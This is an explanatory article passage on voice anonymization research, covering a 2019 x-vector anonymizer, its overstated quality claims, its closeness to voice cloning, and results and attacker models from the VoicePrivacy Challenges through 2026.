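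The claims about sound quality are harder to defend, because the loss was more than slight. When 296 listeners rated the speech on a scale from 1 to 5, the original recordings had a mean opinion score of 4.05 and the processed versions scored between 2.31 and 3.25, a drop of 0.8 to 1.7 points. The 2019 paper nevertheless claims "negligible degradation" in its introduction and says in its conclusion that quality was "only slightly degraded". The 2021 survey likewise reports no major degradation in listeners' ratings.

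Switching identities may have reduced quality only slightly by itself. Speech that the system regenerated with the speaker's own x-vector also scored far below the originals, and moving to a more distant pseudo-speaker lowered the ratings only a little further. But users can't switch identities without regenerating their speech. The researchers also relied on P.563, an automatic measure of speech quality, which showed little or no loss. As with the cleaned Obama recordings, an automatic measure did not detect a problem that listeners could hear.

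Listeners also judged whether the anonymized and original recordings came from the same person. They answered "different" more often as the dissimilarity increased, which Fang and colleagues took to mean that the system hid identities sufficiently well. But a friend who knows the speaker's habits would have an easier task than strangers comparing two clips. The researchers set out to change only timbre, the character of the sound apart from its pitch. The system keeps the F0, and it also keeps the speaking rate and pauses because the PPG fixes the timing of each sound.

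Their verifier was poorly suited to detecting what remained, because it also used x-vectors, the representation that the anonymizer replaces. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues argue in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* that verifiers focused on timbre can overestimate the protection for this reason. Todisco and Evans, who were also on the 2019 team, are among the coauthors.

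The test also doesn't show how well the system works for new speakers. All 11 test speakers were among the 68 people whose speech had trained the acoustic model and the source-filter model, although the test used different recordings of them. Fang and colleagues wrote that these models must be trained on speech from the system's potential users, which would be inconvenient for a public service that constantly gains new ones. The system might produce worse speech for someone whose voice wasn't in the training data. It might also protect that person better, if the models had learned to associate a familiar speaker's PPGs and pitch with that speaker's real voice.

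The verifier also had no anonymized speech for comparison, so the test represents an attacker who doesn't know that the speaker used an anonymizer. The test leaves out voice cloning, the attack that motivated the work. A clone trained on anonymized speech should, in theory, imitate the pseudo-speaker, and the raised EERs make this plausible, but the researchers did not train such a clone and try it on a verifier.

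### Turning the anonymizer into an imitator

Fang and colleagues presented their system as a way to protect privacy, but built it from voice imitation technology. They took the PPG from earlier work on voice conversion and described their acoustic model as similar to the one in the Obama study. The two models have the same sequence of layers and differ mainly in their input, which is written text in the Obama version.

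*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a database of fake speech for testing spoofing countermeasures, and one of the database's text-to-speech attacks also uses a neural source-filter model. Wang and colleagues explained that this kind of model could appeal to attackers because it is much faster than WaveNet. Five of the anonymizer's seven authors also worked on the database.

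Given its design, the anonymizer could become a voice converter with one change. The acoustic model accepts any x-vector, whether an average of 200 strangers or that of one real person. If the user supplied a particular person's x-vector, the system would produce the recorded words in an approximation of that person's voice. The imitator would need a recording of the victim, but not a transcript or recordings of both speakers reading the same sentences. Later researchers have treated the two tasks as closely related. *Design Choices* discusses anonymization as an application of voice conversion or speech synthesis, and *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* (2025) describes the first x-vector anonymizer as working through voice conversion.

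The imitation may still have been poor in 2019. Some of the same researchers tried something similar with text-to-speech in *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech* (Cooper, Lai and colleagues, 2019). They gave a synthesizer real people's x-vectors, and listeners rated the likeness from 1 (definitely a different speaker) to 4 (definitely the same). The average was 2.93 for people whose speech had trained the synthesizer, but only 1.86 and 2.37 for two groups of new speakers, whose real speech scored about 2.8 after passing through the same vocoder. A new speaker's x-vector evidently captured part of the voice, but not enough for a convincing imitation.

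Vocoder drift would also be a problem for an imitator, who has to match a particular voice. Someone trying to hide may not care if the output misses the pseudo-speaker, as long as it is far from the original voice. So the 2019 design was probably better at hiding people than at copying them.

Better synthesizers reduced this gap. *ESPnet2-TTS* (2021), which describes an open-source speech synthesis toolkit, reports natural speech even for people whose voices were not in the training data. The system imitated a person more closely when it averaged x-vectors from many of their recordings than when it used a single recording. This averaging evens out the differences between recordings and leaves a clearer description of the voice. The anonymizer uses the same arithmetic across many speakers, which removes much of what makes each of them recognizable.

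Publishing an anonymizer's code probably adds little danger today, because a fraudster can get a better clone more easily from a commercial service. The harder problem is that concealment helps both good and bad people. A journalist's source could use it to speak publicly without losing a job, and a blackmailer could use it to make threatening calls. An improvement that makes the source harder to recognize will generally make the blackmailer harder to recognize too.

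*Evasion and obfuscation in automatic speaker verification* (Alegre, Soldi and Evans, 2014) treated voice concealment as a threat to surveillance, because it can keep a system from recognizing the person being sought. In a companion paper, *Evasion and obfuscation in speaker recognition surveillance and forensics* (2014), the three and two colleagues tested six speaker recognition systems and considered possible countermeasures. Five years later, Evans coauthored the anonymizer paper, which cited the earlier work as having a closely related goal. According to that paper, the main difference was that the earlier work had measured only the damage to speaker verification, not the effect on speech quality.

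Investigators may at least be able to tell that a voice is artificial. Turner and colleagues argued that averaged voices are easier to distinguish from real ones because they are unusually alike, and counted this as a loss of privacy. Police could use the difference to recognize that a caller is using an anonymizer, but an employer could also use it to find out which recordings on a website came from somebody with a reason to hide.

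## How the anonymizer fared in the VoicePrivacy Challenge

Fang and colleagues had to choose their own test speakers, attacker and measures in 2019 because research on speaker anonymization had no common data, protocol or metric. Even when two teams both reported a high equal error rate (EER), nobody could tell which had hidden its speakers better. The first VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020, gave every team the same test recordings, evaluation software and measures, along with two working anonymizers to improve on. The main one, B1, is adapted from the 2019 system.

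Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021) report the detailed results in *Supplementary material to the paper The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*. Its 14 authors include five of the seven people who wrote the 2019 anonymizer paper (Wang, Yamagishi, Todisco, Evans and Bonastre), but not Echizen. He did not coauthor the evaluation plans for any of the four challenges so far. He also did not coauthor *Design Choices*, the study by Srivastava and colleagues that adapted the method for 2020, although VoicePersonae, a project he took part in, helped to fund it. His contribution to the challenge was therefore the 2019 method, which it used as a starting point.

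### What changed in 2020

| | 2019 anonymizer | 2020 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Phoneme posteriorgram (PPG) | Bottleneck features |
| Training speech for the synthesizer | 68 speakers, including the test speakers | Audiobook readers, not including the test speakers |
| Pool of voices | 7,325 celebrities | 1,160 audiobook readers |
| Distance between voices | Cosine | PLDA |
| Pseudo-speaker | Average of near, random or moderately similar voices | Average of 100 voices picked at random from the 200 farthest |

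Bottleneck features come from a deliberately narrow layer inside a speech recognizer. This layer compresses each slice of sound into a short list of numbers (256 in the challenge's later version). The features resemble the hidden-layer PPG of 2019.

PLDA, or probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, is a statistical model of how x-vectors differ between people and between recordings of one person. It scores a pair of x-vectors like this:

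PLDA score = log (probability of the pair if one person spoke / probability if two people spoke)

If a pair is eight times as probable under the first assumption, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. Srivastava and colleagues used the negative of the score as a distance. They found that choosing voices by this distance hid speakers better than choosing them by cosine distance when the attacker also used the anonymizer.

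They also compared ways of choosing the pseudo-speaker. Using the voices farthest from the original speaker's worked best against an attacker who knew nothing about the anonymizer. Averaging voices from a single cluster of similar speakers worked better against an attacker who also used the anonymizer. They recommended a large cluster, with the sex of the new voice chosen at random. The official baseline nevertheless used the farthest voices, and still did in 2024, so its scores may understate how well an averaged voice can work.

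### One speaker and three attackers

Suppose the woman who said "meet me at the station" posts the anonymized recording, and someone trying to identify her has a recording of a conference talk in her real voice. The challenge's organizers defined three such attackers, who differ in what they know.

An ignorant attacker doesn't know that she used an anonymizer and compares the posted recording with the unaltered talk. The 2019 test used this attacker. A lazy-informed attacker knows which system she used and runs the talk through it before comparing, though perhaps with different settings. A semi-informed attacker does that too, but first anonymizes many recordings of other people and retrains the speaker verifier on them, so it can tell people apart after anonymization.

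The baseline's results on the main test set, averaged over men and women, were:

| Attacker | EER |
|---|---|
| Any, with no anonymization | 4.39% |
| Ignorant | 49.69% |
| Lazy-informed | 34.44% |
| Semi-informed | 11.46% |

The ignorant attacker does no better than chance, while the semi-informed attacker is right almost nine times out of ten at the threshold where the EER is measured. On another of the challenge's test sets, the three EERs were 50.83%, 31.14% and 16.04%, so the pattern is not limited to one group of speakers.

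The word error rate (WER) is the same in all three cases because the attacker's knowledge doesn't change the recording. Srivastava and colleagues measured 6.71% for the farthest-voice system, compared with 4.15% for the original speech. That is a much smaller loss than in 2019, although the test speech and the recognizer also changed.

An anonymizer can defeat the first attacker and fail against the third. Suppose a voice were a single number, and the anonymizer added 10 to everyone's. A woman at 1.0 would become 11.0, and a second speaker at 2.0 would become 12.0. The ignorant attacker, who compares 11.0 with the original recordings, would pick the second speaker because 2.0 is closer than 1.0. But an attacker who runs the original recordings through the same anonymizer would get 11.0 and 12.0 again, and could match both speakers exactly.

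One challenge entry, K2 from a team in Kyoto, came close to this. Its EER was 43.87% against the ignorant attacker but only 2.48% against the lazy-informed one, lower than for the original speech. K2 seems to have given each speaker a new voice that was distinctive and easy to reproduce.

The baseline failed less badly, but its output still carried traces of the original speaker. An ordinary verifier had difficulty distinguishing the anonymized voices, but it did much better after Tomashenko and colleagues retrained it on anonymized speech.

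Srivastava and colleagues had left out a better-informed attacker, who knows the anonymizer's exact settings and uses them to create training data, because they considered it "not very realistic". From 2022 onward, the official privacy tests used only the semi-informed attacker, who retrains without knowing the exact settings. This choice seems right for a privacy tool, since the code is public and a determined attacker can do the retraining.

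### What still gives the speaker away

The baseline leaves the speaker's pitch and timing unchanged. Later systems suggest that this matters a lot, although the effects of pitch and timing are hard to separate. In the 2024 challenge, a team from the telecommunications company Orange submitted one system that predicted new pitch and timing from the speech sounds, and another that copied both from the original recording. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report an EER of 28.45% for the first and 15.24% for the second. The first also had about twice the WER, 8.16% against 3.86%.

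Changing pitch alone helped much less. When the Orange team added random noise to the F0 of a similar system, the EER rose only from 15.37% to 17.26%. Another team multiplied the F0 by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which raised the EER by less than one percentage point. A third team smoothed the pitch curve of one of the 2024 baselines. Tomashenko and colleagues list an EER of 42.75% for the smoothed system, up from 34.34% for the baseline, but a later paper from the French research institute EURECOM gives 33.2% for the smoothed system. If the lower figure is right, smoothing did not raise the EER. Rhythm may well be the bigger problem, as other studies have found that attackers can exploit the durations of sounds after anonymization.

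The features that carry the words also carry some of the speaker's identity. One remedy is vector quantization, which replaces each list of numbers with the closest entry in a fixed set. If one person's vowel is 0.71 and another's is 0.78, and the closest entry for both is 0.75, the difference disappears. Two of the 2024 baselines, B5 and B6, use this method. B6 has the same general type of recognizer as B1, and its EER was 21.15% compared with 6.08% for B1, but its WER was three times as high. B5 added a stronger recognizer and did better than B6 on both measures, with an EER of 34.34% and a WER of 4.37%. These results don't show the effect of quantization alone, because both baselines also replace the averaged voice with that of a single person from the training data. Researchers still use quantization, and *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes it as a way to control how much information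 an anonymizer keeps.

Averaged pseudo-speakers also sound alike. The 2020 organizers measured how much more similar two recordings of the same person are than recordings of two different people. On the main test set, the baseline reduced this difference to roughly a tenth of its original size. To fix this, Turner and colleagues generated x-vectors that vary as much as those of real people. This raised the EER against the semi-informed attacker from 11.46% to 21.38%, one of the two best results that year. But by the organizers' measure, the finished voices were even more alike than the baseline's. The variety in the x-vectors was evidently lost during speech generation, which fits the later finding about vocoder drift.

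B3, another 2024 baseline, uses a GAN to generate a new voice instead of averaging existing ones, and accepts that voice only if it is different enough from the original. B3 also reduces the speech to a phonetic transcription and randomly changes the pitch and energy of each sound, so its EER of 27.32% does not isolate the effect of the generated voices.

### Later challenges and stronger attackers

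The 2022 challenge kept the x-vector baseline in two versions and required systems to preserve intonation. One of these versions became B1 in 2024, when systems had to preserve emotion instead. B1 kept the words well, with a WER of 2.91% compared with 1.85% for the original speech, but it hid almost nobody's identity, with an EER of 6.08% compared with 4.59%. For the women in the test, anonymization even lowered the EER, from 8.76% to 7.47%.

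The organizers tested the anonymizer differently in 2020 and 2024, so the drop from 11.46% to 6.08% does not mean that it got worse. The test recordings came from the same collection, but the 2024 challenge used a newer verifier and required systems to choose a pseudo-speaker separately for each utterance. The 2020 rules had given each speaker one new voice throughout. The per-utterance rule probably made the attacker stronger, because a verifier trained on fixed new voices can learn to recognize those voices, while one trained on voices that change with every utterance has to find whatever stays the same, which comes from the real speaker. The organizers had also changed the speech recognizer, so the two WERs are not comparable either.

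Other systems did far better in 2024. Of 36 entries, six had an EER of at least 40%. The highest, 49.53%, came from a Johns Hopkins University system that transcribes the speech and has a synthesizer read out the transcript. The system discards the speaker's pitch, rhythm and accent, but its WER was only 3.75%. However, an emotion recognizer correctly identified the emotion in only 30.6% of its output, compared with 71.1% of the original speech. Guessing among the four possible emotions would give 25%. A system from Nanjing had a lower EER, 34.52%, but its WER was 2.37% and emotion recognition was 61% accurate on its output.

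In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024), the organizers invited teams to build better attackers against three of the 2024 baselines and four of the entries that had scored 40% or more. The best attackers cut the EERs substantially and changed the ranking. The size of the drop is unclear because the 2026 account puts the reduced EERs at 20% or more in one passage and below 20% in another. Even at the higher reading, attackers were correct up to 80% of the time against systems that had looked close to perfect.

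The newest edition began in March 2026. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, dropped B1 as a "legacy system" and introduced a stronger attacker. Its verifier trains on about 9,000 hours of converted speech before adapting to the anonymizer under test. The effect on the remaining baselines was large:

| Baseline | EER in 2024 | EER in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
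| B3 (transcription and an invented voice) | 27.32% | 16.85% |
| B4 (neural audio codec) | 30.27% | 14.33% |
| B5 (vector quantization) | 34.34% | 21.28% |

The new test also compares women's voices with men's, which can make impostors easier to reject, so the attacker may not account for the whole drop.

A new multilingual track still includes a system related to B1, called BM1. It replaces the English speech recognizer with HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabeled speech, but otherwise has much the same design. BM1's EER averaged 2.37% over French, Spanish, English and German. In each language it was lower than the EER for the original speech, so the design that Echizen and his colleagues introduced offers no measurable protection against this attacker.

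Another multilingual baseline, BM3, transcribes the speech and generates new pitch and timing from the text. Its average EER was 40.54%, the highest of any baseline in the plan. BM2, which differs only in starting from the speaker's own pitch and timing, had an average EER of 11.81%. However, BM3's average WER was 21.97%, or roughly one error for every five words.

*Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) turns XTTSv2, an existing voice-cloning model, into an anonymizer without retraining it. The 2019 design had raised the opposite possibility, that an anonymizer could be turned into an imitator. *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking* (2026) is part of research on anonymization that someone can later undo. Reversible systems could help investigators identify a blackmailer, but a journalist's source would have to trust whoever can restore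 the voice.

### What the EER can miss

The EER has drawn sharp criticism from EURECOM, where Evans and Todisco work. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, presented by Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues at a conference in June 2026, argues that the EER can give a misleading picture of privacy. It describes only one threshold, and a real attacker may mind one kind of error much more than the other. For example, a stalker looking for one person might be willing to check twenty wrong recordings to avoid missing the right one.

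Their alternative, similarity rank disclosure, comes from earlier work by Bäckström and colleagues. It treats the attack as a search through a list of known speakers. For each anonymized recording, the attacker ranks the known voices from most to least similar, and the evaluator notes where the true speaker comes. After many recordings, the evaluator knows how often the true speaker lands at each rank, and can calculate how much information each rank gives away:

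disclosure in bits = log₂ (number of known speakers × share of recordings at that rank)

Chandra and colleagues used 40 speakers. With perfect anonymization, the true speaker would come first in one in 40 recordings (2.5%), and the disclosure at first place would be log₂ 1, or zero bits. If the true speaker came first 5% of the time, the attacker's chance of success would be doubled and the disclosure would be one bit. Identifying the speaker every time would disclose about 5.3 bits. The method also gives an average over all recordings, so it can distinguish a small leak for everyone from a large leak for a few.

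Two of the 2024 systems had almost the same EER but differed widely in how often a retrained verifier ranked the true speaker first. T8-5, which randomly alternates between transcription and voice conversion, had an EER of 40.9%, and the true speaker came first 4.6% of the time. T10-2, which uses a neural audio codec, had an EER of 40.8%, but the true speaker came first 69% of the time.

This is good evidence that T10-2's score was undeserved, but weaker evidence against the EER itself. The rules required teams to anonymize their training data utterance by utterance. The T10-2 team did not, which weakened the attacker. Chandra and colleagues also suspect that the comparison recordings kept the speakers' original voices. If so, the official test was in effect using the ignorant attacker of 2020 again. Their own test avoided the problem by pooling all the recordings, and an EER calculated on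 the same pool might have exposed it too.

Similarity rank disclosure also depends on the attacker. B5 looked perfect against an ordinary verifier, which ranked the true speaker first exactly 2.5% of the time, but a retrained verifier did so 7.6% of the time. Chandra and colleagues warn that any measure can overestimate privacy if the attack is weak.

The better argument against the EER is that it averages over many people and recordings. Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) calculated the loss of privacy for single utterances in the 2024 systems. Even where the EER was 48%, the worst cases disclosed one bit, which doubled an attacker's chance of identifying those speakers compared with guessing.
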